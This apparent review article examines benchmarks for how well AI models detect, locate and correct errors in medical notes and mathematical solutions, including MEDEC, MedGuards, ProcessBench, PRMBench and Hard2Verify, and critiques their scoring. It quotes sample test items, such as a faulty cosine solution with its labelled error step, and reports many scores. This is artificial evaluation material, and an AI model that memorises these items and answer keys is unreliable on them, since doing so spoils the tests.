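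DeepSeek-R1's English scores are also hard to interpret. A model's flag and sentence scores will be nearly equal if it locates every error it detects, but also if it calls almost every note correct. DeepSeek-R1 could be calling almost every note correct, since its flag score is only 58%. Separate scores for faulty and correct notes would show whether it is.

MedErrBench scores corrections by similarity, as MEDEC does, but it also gives a detector full marks for proposing no correction when a note is correct. Ma and colleagues found that this inflated the Arabic correction scores of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that often proposed no correction. Under this rule, a detector that never proposed a correction would get full marks on 450 of the 925 notes in MEDEC's test set, and would average 0.49 even if every missed error scored zero.

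### Newer scores on MEDEC

MedGuards has the highest flag accuracy of the systems discussed here, at 77.0%, between the two doctors' scores. It uses several copies of a model. Two copies each decide whether the note contains an error, and give their reasons and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third copy reads both sets of reasons and decides. The system finds the faulty sentence in the same way, and a final copy rewrites it. With Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro as the model, flag accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.0% and sentence accuracy from 31.8% to 71.6%.

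Ma and colleagues credit the discussion between copies for much of the gain, but their own counts suggest otherwise. The two Doubao copies agreed on 818 notes and were right about 658 of them. They disagreed on 107, and the third copy made the right choice in 50 of these, or 47%. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one of them must be right, so tossing a coin would have done as well. It also follows that the first two copies were right on average about

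(658 + 107 / 2) / 925 ≈ 76.9%

of the time before any discussion. The improvement over 69.6% therefore seems to come from asking the model for a reasoned verdict on one question at a time, rather than from having the copies argue.

Much of the gain in finding the faulty sentence may come from a simpler part of MedGuards, in which the model writes out the sentence and a program finds the closest match in the note. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this gave 61% accuracy. When the model had to output the sentence's number instead, accuracy was 36%, lower than the 41.5% that Ma and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0 Flash without MedGuards. Some of the low scores for finding the sentence on these benchmarks may therefore reflect difficulty giving the right sentence number rather than difficulty recognizing medical errors.

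For corrections, MedGuards introduces a score that gives extra weight to the important medical words:

score = 0.5 × (share of the reference's keywords in the correction) + 0.5 × (average text similarity)

The new score penalises a model that writes "hepatitis A" where the reference names the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni*, even if the rest of the sentence matches. But because keywords must match exactly, it could also penalise a synonym such as "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" more than the old score did. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

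MedGuards also gives full marks, as MedErrBench does, when the detector rightly leaves a correct note alone. Its highest ROUGE-1 score of 0.72 therefore isn't evidence that it corrects errors better than o1-preview, which scored 0.69 under MEDEC's stricter rule.

Two doctors also rated 80 corrections from 0 to 3, 20 from each of two models with and without MedGuards. Rescaled so that the maximum is 1, the average rating rose with MedGuards from 0.43 to 0.48 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.38 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. ROUGE-1, which measures text similarity, rose much more, from 0.38 to 0.54 and from 0.30 to 0.57. The ratings are rough, because each average covers only 20 corrections and the doctors gave the same rating only 57.5% of the time. They still suggest that ROUGE-1 exaggerated the improvement and that these fairly weak models' corrections were mediocre.

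*MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on what appear to be the 597 public notes. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 62.1% on detecting whether a note contained an error and 48.9% on locating the sentence with the error. Both scores are lower than the 72.9% and 68.8% that o1-preview achieved on the exam-based texts in 2024. Several well-known models did far worse on detection: Mistral Large 3 scored 32.8%, Qwen3-235B 17.1% and Microsoft's Phi-4 3.0%.

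The near-zero scores are weak evidence about the models' ability to find errors. Kanithi and colleagues interpret them as a failure to verify clinical facts, but the models more likely gave their answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Ignorance alone can't explain the scores, because a detector that flagged every note would be right about half the time. Qwen3-235B also answered 82% of the MedQA questions correctly in the same study, and MEDEC's public notes were made from MedQA questions.

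*MEDIC* also scores corrections by text similarity, although its own results cast doubt on the method. Kanithi and colleagues found almost no correlation between text similarity and their measures of factual accuracy for notes written from doctor-patient conversations.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) replaces text similarity with grading by language models. It uses the same 597 public notes, and two models grade each answer, usually GPT-5 mini and either Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast. A judge with medical knowledge can accept a synonym or ignore a harmless explanation, so this should remove the penalties that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received. But it adds uncertainty, because scores then depend on the judge's assessment as well as the annotators' labels. Warner and colleagues found that some models had enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers.

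Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did best on the group of open-ended medical tasks that includes MEDEC. They won 64% and 62% of their comparisons with other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. These win rates combine many tasks, such as answering patients' questions and writing notes, so they don't show which model is best at finding errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MEDEC*, which covers 13 models' judgments of whether each of 597 notes contains an error, lists the test as not yet saturated.

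## Can models locate the error in a mathematical solution?

Much of the work on locating errors in mathematics began with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on individual solution steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected the labels to train models rather than to test them (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023).

### Step labels and process reward models

The solutions in PRM800K come from a version of GPT-4 working on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea). They knew the right final answer but had no worked solution to compare with. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

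Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing mistakes because obvious ones teach a model little. They trained a model on the labels collected so far, used it to rate new solutions, and sent labellers the highly rated solutions that had wrong final answers. Each of these contained at least one step that the model had rated incorrectly. Because of this selection, only about 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer.

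A model trained on such labels, called a process reward model, reads a solution and outputs the probability that each step is right. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score whole solutions, and judged the model by how often the highest-scoring solution had the right final answer. When the model scored many solutions per problem, this happened for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

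A process reward model needs a threshold to serve as a detector. The first step that scores below the threshold is the model's prediction of where the error is. A reward model trained only on whole solutions can also serve as a detector. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this by comparing the model's score at the end of each step with its score at the end of the previous step.

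PRM800K is poorly suited to testing detectors because most of its faulty solutions end at the first error, so a detector could get most of them right by always naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues found only 90 usable complete solutions in its test set and built ProcessBench to provide more.

### How ProcessBench was built

ProcessBench takes its problems from four public collections. It has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 for each of three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, some splitting their work into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs. To make the divisions more consistent, Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had the model Qwen2.5-72B insert new ones. Qwen altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer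 had changed.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions and told them to check every step anyway. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label.

Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never reached that point, about 30% of the total. The first three experts had all agreed on 47.8% of the remaining faulty Omni-MATH solutions and 66.7% of the remaining faulty GSM8K solutions. The discarded solutions were probably harder than average, so ProcessBench may be somewhat easier than checking unfiltered model solutions.

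They also removed the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no labelled error, a kind that BIG-Bench Mistake kept.

### A false identity in step 2

One problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model's solution begins as follows, with steps numbered from zero and slightly shortened.

- **Step 0.** The cosine function repeats every 360°.
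- **Step 1.** 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- **Step 2.** Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos (180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos (−28°).
- **Step 3.** Cosine is an even function, so cos (−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The label is 2, because step 2 omits the minus sign from the identity cos (180° − θ) = −cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry means cos θ = cos (360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152. Step 3 is true but carries the mistake forward, and a detector that answers 3 gets no credit.

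QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, located this error. It first expressed uncertainty about the identity and recalled several others. Then it tried θ = 30°, found that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and answered 2. This numerical test is not in the solution, so the model had to devise it.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Experts then found errors in many of the solutions with right final answers.

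| Source of problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rises with difficulty for all of the generators. Some of these errors may be gaps rather than false statements, since the annotators also counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Checking only final answers would pass 259 of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

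This is a problem for a cheaper alternative to paying experts for step labels. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, was trained on labels that estimate how likely each step is to lead to the right final answer. If a model can reach the right answer in spite of a false step, the false step gets a good label. The labels also depend on the model that completes the solution from each step, and a sound step will look bad if that model is too weak to finish the problem.

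Math-Shepherd scores 31.5 on ProcessBench (all ProcessBench scores here are the special F1 explained earlier). A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K scores 56.5. The two started from different base models, so not all of the gap comes from the labels.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares the labels more cleanly, because it varies them and keeps the base model fixed. Final-answer labels alone gave a score of 56.2, nearly as high as the 58.3 from human step labels alone, and the two together gave 65.8. The setup probably favored final-answer labels, because the experiment used only a fifth of PRM800K and a model had already filtered the final-answer data to remove many of the cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed.

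A right answer can also follow a wrong step because the generator notices the mistake and repairs it. The same paper allows for this by predicting two probabilities for each step: a, the chance that the step breaks a sound solution, and b, the chance that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

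Suppose an earlier mistake has lowered p to 0.1, and the next step looks like a repair, with b = 0.8 and a = 0.05. Then p rises to 0.095 + 0.72, or about 0.82. Setting b to zero throughout lowered the ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points. The small drop makes sense, since ProcessBench tests only for the first error and gives no credit for recognising a later repair.

A detector's ability to pick solutions with right final answers is a poor guide to how well it locates errors, just as a right final answer is a poor guide to whether a solution's steps are right. The model trained on final-answer labels alone picked right solutions out of a batch almost as often as the full version (74.2% against 74.4%), but was nearly ten points worse at locating errors. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared seven process reward models in a similar way and found essentially no correlation between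 picking right answers and judging steps. However, all seven were within 2.4 points of each other at picking answers, so there was little variation in which a correlation could show.

### Scores in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models as error detectors, and also prompted general language models to find the first wrong paragraph.

| Detector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
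|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Process reward model trained by Zheng and colleagues | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

Skywork-PRM-7B was the best existing process reward model, but it scored poorly on olympiad problems. Its threshold had been set on GSM8K, but choosing the best possible threshold for Omni-MATH only raised its score there from 21.0 to 23.1, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the poor result.

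QwQ-32B-Preview's published lead over GPT-4o depends on how the models were run. Zheng and colleagues ran the open language models eight times on each solution and took the most common answer, but ran GPT-4o and o1-mini only once per solution. In a single run that always picked the likeliest next word, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged about 49, well below GPT-4o, though that setting may suit a reasoning model badly.

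### Why prompted models did better

In 2024 the best prompted models were much better at locating errors than process reward models, although only the process reward models were trained for this task. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a prompted model benefits from writing out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, as QwQ-32B-Preview did when it tried θ = 30°. An ordinary process reward model outputs its scores directly, so it cannot work through such a test first.

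Newer results support this. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on ProcessBench with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a very small model, from 54.1 to 73.6, and that of Qwen3-8B from 59.3 to 75.7. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.5's score rose from 72.7 to 80.1, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 83.4 to 84.4.

Most process reward models also judge each step without seeing the steps that follow. They may therefore flag an unusual step as the first error even though it turns out to be useful later. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that their detector marked the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

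However, the prompted models that did well were mostly much larger than the process reward models, or were reasoning models, or both. At equal size, trained models scored higher than prompted ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it, and 56.5 after they trained it on PRM800K. At 72 billion parameters, the prompted Qwen2.5-Math model scored 45.5, while the process reward model of the same family and size scored 78.3. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports gains of 8 to 14 points over a prompted baseline without using step labels.

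Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in GPRM, a process reward model that writes an analysis of each step before judging it. The analysis covers whether the step is valid in itself, agrees with earlier steps, is used reasonably by later ones, and still serves the original question. GPRM's input also includes its own verdicts on the earlier steps, whereas GPT-4's did not when it checked BIG-Bench Mistake traces one step at a time.

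### The newest ProcessBench scores

| Detector | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Prompted, with extended reasoning | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted, with extended reasoning | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted, with extended reasoning | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 77.8 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | Process reward model with written analysis | 75.8 |

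The gap between the two kinds of detector has narrowed to about six points, but progress among process reward models seems to have slowed. The top two date from early 2025, and GPRM, from November 2026, doesn't beat them. Zhang and colleagues claim that GPRM leads strong baselines by 5.4 points, but in their own table it is 1.5 points ahead of GenPRM-7B, a model half its size that scores 74.3.

Oddly, none of the newer models matches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. Differences in method may account for the gap. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, who took a vote over eight attempts, but 52.6 in those by Sun and colleagues, who averaged three runs. Test conditions can therefore shift a score by more than the 3.5 points between o1-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mistakes in the labels may also lower strong models' scores. The table omits the strongest models of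 late 2026, so it probably understates how well models can now locate errors.

GPT-5.5 may trail Gemini because it often flags an error too early. Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben, a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems in the same format as ProcessBench. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 named a step before the labelled first error in 41.7% of the faulty solutions, compared with 24.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An early flag counts as a miss even if it marks a real error that the annotators overlooked. The process reward models mostly failed by accepting the first wrong step as correct.

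LSR-Ben also shows that the skill of process reward models in mathematics carries over poorly to other subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 37.4 on it, less than half its ProcessBench score, while Gemini 3.8 Flash falls only to 64.4, the highest score on LSR-Ben. VersaPRM, which was trained on other subjects as well as mathematics, scores only 51.5 on ProcessBench, but its 34.1 on LSR-Ben is higher than the score of every mathematical process reward model except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The change of subject is not the only reason LSR-Ben is harder, since its solutions are about twice as long as those in ProcessBench.

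### Benchmarks that also require an explanation

ProcessBench cannot show when a detector identifies the right step for the wrong reason. MR-GSM8K, released in 2023, and its successor MR-Ben test for this by having the detector explain the error as well as locate it. According to Song and colleagues, MR-GSM8K has 2,999 test cases and MR-Ben has 5,975, all labelled by people. MR-GSM8K uses grade-school problems, while MR-Ben is somewhat harder and takes some of its questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects.

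The full MR-Ben task asks a model to locate the first error, explain it and correct it. Process reward models that output only numbers can't explain or correct errors, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses only the location part, scored with the same F1 as ProcessBench. This omits the explanation and correction tasks that made MR-Ben different, leaving another test of localisation on a different set of problems.

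### PRMBench and its nine kinds of planted error

Song and colleagues built PRMBench to find out which kinds of mistake detectors miss. This is hard to learn from natural errors because some kinds are rare, so they had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases and 83,456 labelled steps. A typical solution has 13 steps, about two of them wrong, and the detector has to judge every step rather than stop at the first error.

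Some of the flaws are false statements or contradictions between steps. Others are harder to notice, such as a missing condition, or a rule that is valid in one area of mathematics but not in the problem at hand. The flaws also include steps that are correct but redundant, and reasoning that circles back to where it began. Redundancy would not count as an error in ProcessBench, so the same verdict can be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other. One of the nine categories contains no errors, only alternative correct solutions that test whether detectors accept unfamiliar methods.

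Volunteers reviewed a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the edits to be correct. The score is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for right steps. People scored 83.8. The best models of early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini attempted only 394 cases. Most detectors did worse on redundancy and circular reasoning than on false statements. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, for instance, averaged 54.6 on the first group and 73.9 on the second.

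Many process reward models accepted most steps, whether right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the right steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the right steps and catching 58.2% of the wrong ones.

GPRM has the most recent PRMBench score, 74.6, which is still nine points below the human score. This score may be inflated because PRMBench consists of altered PRM800K solutions and GPRM was trained partly on PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli exclude all models trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench comparison. The overlap probably had little effect on GPRM's score. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 after its first stage of training, which used a different dataset, and 73.9 after the stage that used PRM800K. But the first stage's dataset consisted of solutions with errors planted by type, much as in PRMBench, and this similarity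 may have helped.

### Proofs by frontier models

The generators in ProcessBench are open models from 2024, and their mistakes may be easier to find than those of stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects natural errors from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the leading models of 2025. These models attempted 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. More than three-quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions. Many of these questions require a proof, and a detector can't check a proof by comparing the proof's last line with a known answer.

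The benchmark contains only 200 solutions, but labeling them took over 500 hours. Specialists, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked all 1,860 steps, and each solution went through three rounds of review. They marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake or invokes a result without properly justifying it. By this standard, 58% of the steps are right, and only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are entirely correct.

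GPT-5, the best of 29 detectors, scored 69.7 at locating the first error, under the same formula as ProcessBench. Its score rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the answer. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step forces closer inspection, which helps only if the detector is capable of it. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% on the simpler question of whether a solution contains any error. All of these detectors are from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

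Weaker detectors failed because they accepted nearly every solution. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, and the published averages imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located roughly 1% of the errors. Pandit and colleagues describe most of the smaller models as worse than random guessing, but they take 50 as the score for guessing. Guessing both the verdict and the step would score only about 10 on this benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B is also below that score, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, at 37.3, is well above it.

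These proofs are difficult to check because a wrong step can look like competent algebra. For example, in a problem from the 2023 Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment, but the annotators objected that equality at one point doesn't make the coefficients match.

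Detectors improved with more reasoning, but repeated attempts helped little. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned at high rather than low effort, its score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored about the same when its answer was decided by majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts. Repeated runs also did little for GPT-4 on ReaLMistake.

How often models caught errors also depended on which model wrote the solution. The three models that Pandit and colleagues tested as both generators and checkers all caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini found its own mistakes less often than it found other models' mistakes.

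Pandit and colleagues also report that models usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a detector that accepts every step would match the share solved correctly without finding any errors. To beat that share, a detector only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

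### Where the rankings disagree

The three columns below measure different things, so scores are comparable only within a column. Qwen3 was tested with extended reasoning.

| Detector | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | | 34.3 |
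| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 32.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 63.6 | |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 8.4 |

QwQ-32B-Preview scores almost ten points higher than GPT-4o on ProcessBench but three points lower on PRMBench. QwQ's ProcessBench score comes from a vote over eight attempts, which is a simpler explanation for the reversal than the difference between natural and planted errors, because GPT-4o is ahead on both benchmarks when each model gets a single attempt.

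Skywork-PRM-7B trails QwQ-32B-Preview by 29 points on ProcessBench but is slightly ahead of it on PRMBench. This reversal may not be real, because another table in the PRMBench paper lists Skywork-PRM-7B's score as 36.2 instead of 65.1.

The changes on Hard2Verify are harder to dismiss. Universal-PRM-7B nearly ties with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on ProcessBench but is 11 points behind it on Hard2Verify. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are within a point of each other on ProcessBench, but the smaller model leads by seven points on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has only 200 solutions, so chance could account for several points of either gap. Chance can't explain the drop for Llama 3.3 70B, which did respectably at locating errors in solutions from 2024 models but found almost none in solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

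## Can models correct a mistake once it has been found?

In the 2023 dispute over self-correction, Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again after reading the review. Two of the methods they criticised had stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so a model could correct wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, with and without the key. In both cases the models had up to two rounds of revision.

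| | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing could explain GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options, so when an answer is known to be wrong, the model can pick another. Two random picks from the other four options would fix half of the wrong answers and raise the score from 75.8% to about 88%.

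Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than the reverse. Other review prompts didn't help. GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on maths, which is one to three questions out of 200 and could be chance. Llama 2 fell from 62% to between 31% and 42%.

Huang and colleagues found two more flaws in the earlier work. One study had given the model clearer instructions for revising than for answering. When the first prompt was clear too, the first answers scored 81.8% and revising lowered the score to 75.1%. Another study had several copies of a model debate an answer, but didn't compare this with a plain majority vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, the vote scored 88.2% on grade-school maths and the debate scored 83.0%.

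In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the wider literature up to May 2024 and found the same flaws in much of it. They found no major study in which a model, under fair conditions, corrected its answers to general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after training on large amounts of feedback. They conclude that models can revise an answer well if the feedback is good, and that producing good feedback is the bottleneck.

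### The backtracking experiment

Tyen and colleagues tested this idea by giving PaLM 2 the labelled location of the first mistake in its own BIG-Bench Mistake traces. The procedure works as follows on the sorting trace that loses "hypochlorite" in step 4.

1. PaLM 2 writes the trace at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the likeliest next word.
2. The experimenters look up the first mistake. If the trace has none, they leave it alone.
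3. They delete step 4 and everything after it, and PaLM 2 writes a new step 4 from steps 1 to 3. The temperature is now 1, which makes less likely wordings possible.
4. Because PaLM 2 often repeats its old step, they generate eight versions and look for one that differs from the original.
5. PaLM 2 writes the remaining steps at temperature 0.

PaLM 2 wasn't told that there was a mistake. The repair counted as a success if the new final answer was right. As a control, Tyen and colleagues repeated the procedure from randomly chosen steps.

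In the table, "fixed" is the percentage of wrong final answers that became right, and "spoiled" is the percentage of right ones that became wrong. The break-even columns, calculated from the other figures, give the starting accuracy above which backtracking spoils more answers than it fixes.

| Task | True location: fixed / spoiled | Break-even | Random location: fixed / spoiled | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
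| Word sorting | 23.53 / 11.11 | 68% | 11.76 / 15.56 | 43% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.92 / 6.67 | 87% | 20.39 / 6.67 | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.86 / 11.43 | 76% | 21.57 / 13.33 | 62% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.04 / 0 | None | 10.59 / 8.89 | 54% |
| Dyck languages | 18.06 / 6.82 | 73% | 5.16 / 15.91 | 24% |

Knowing the true location of the mistake helped on every task. But restarting from a random step still achieved 29% to 59% of the gain, so part of the benefit comes from having a second try.

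The break-even point follows from a short calculation. Let a be the model's starting accuracy, g the share of wrong answers it fixes and l the share of right answers it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)g is greater than al, which means

a < g / (g + l)

For shuffled objects, correction fixes 43.92% of wrong answers (g) and makes 6.67% of right answers wrong (l), so it raises accuracy only for models that start below about 87%. A model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%, because nearly all of its answers are already right and correction would make some of them wrong.

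The break-even point of 87% is a rough estimate, because only 45 of the shuffled-objects traces had right answers to begin with. The 6.67% loss is three of those traces. Sampling error alone means the true loss could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%, and the break-even point anywhere from 71% to 97%.

The calculation also assumes that a better model would spoil right answers at the same rate, which is probably not the case with true locations. Step 2 leaves clean traces unchanged, so backtracking can only spoil a right answer that the model reached through a faulty step. A model with 99% accuracy probably produces few such answers, which would make the fall to 92.8% too pessimistic. With random locations or a detector that raises false alarms, backtracking can also spoil right answers from clean traces.

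### How accurate the detector has to be

Labelled error locations aren't available in everyday use, so Tyen and colleagues simulated imperfect detectors. A detector with 70% accuracy gave the true location 70% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, once detector accuracy reached about 60% to 70%, the model fixed a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled.

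That threshold suits a model that starts at about 50% accuracy, because correction breaks even at exactly 50% when the share of wrong answers it fixes equals the share of right answers it spoils. A model that starts at 80% breaks even only if the first share is four times the second, so it probably needs a better detector.

The small classifier that Tyen and colleagues trained scored 6% to 38%, far below the threshold, and GPT-4 also fell far short. The newer o3 scores of 64% to 92% would be high enough to guide backtracking by the 2023 standard, at least for PaLM 2's mistakes.

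### Is fixing really the easy part?

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models' ability to correct them is robust. The first claim has good support, but the second is too strong. Even when given the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2 failed to fix between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, also point out that continuing from a correct beginning requires only the abilities needed to solve the problem in the first place.

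Better feedback leads to better corrections. *CriticEval* (2024) had two open models revise the same answers with feedback from different sources. On tasks with objective scoring, InternLM2-20B scored 10.3 with its own feedback and 50.5 with feedback written by people, while Llama 2 70B went from 5.3 to 42.3. The human feedback may include part of the correction, so the gain may not come entirely from knowing where the error is.

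*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gave models a weaker hint. The benchmark contains about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and simple algorithms, and 48.4% of the answers are right. In one condition, models revised only the wrong answers. In another, they decided for themselves what to change.

| | Solving from scratch | Correcting, without the hint | Correcting only wrong answers |
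|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.7 | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 74.8 |

The last column includes the 48.4% of answers that were already right. Of the wrong answers, Llama 2 7B fixed about 5%, GPT-3.5 about 25% and GPT-4 about 51%. The hint mostly kept the weakest model from changing right answers to wrong ones. Telling a model that its answer is wrong doesn't help much if it can't solve the problem.

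When GPT-4 corrects answers, it may be doing little more than solving the questions again. It fixed about half of the wrong answers. It also scored 74.3% when solving all the questions from scratch, so even if it solved every question that already had a right answer, it must have solved about half of the rest. By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5 solved at least 28% of the questions with wrong answers from scratch but fixed only 25%. Lin and colleagues suggest that seeing wrong answers misleads models. In mathematics, corrections improved on the original answers only for models that could solve more than 41% of the problems themselves.

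Li found a similar gap between finding and fixing errors in 346 wrong solutions to grade-school problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions but fixed only 27% when told to recheck them. When told which step it had identified as wrong, it fixed only 15%. With the same kind of hint, Claude 3 Haiku's correction rate fell from 29% to 13%, while DeepSeek's chat model corrected 8 of its 30 errors instead of 5. The hints may often have pointed to the wrong step, which can be worse than giving no location.

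Li also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix, because DeepSeek's model was the most accurate of the three but fixed the smallest share of its errors. With only 30 errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The two weaker models fixed more than 60% of their errors in three rounds, but Li used the best round and tested only wrong solutions, so the figure doesn't account for correct solutions the models might have made wrong.

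GPT-6 Astra did much better in 2026, when only about a fifth of its attempts to repair confirmed errors failed. Correcting errors was a serious weakness of models in 2023 and 2024, but this weakness seems to shrink as models get better at solving the underlying problems.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

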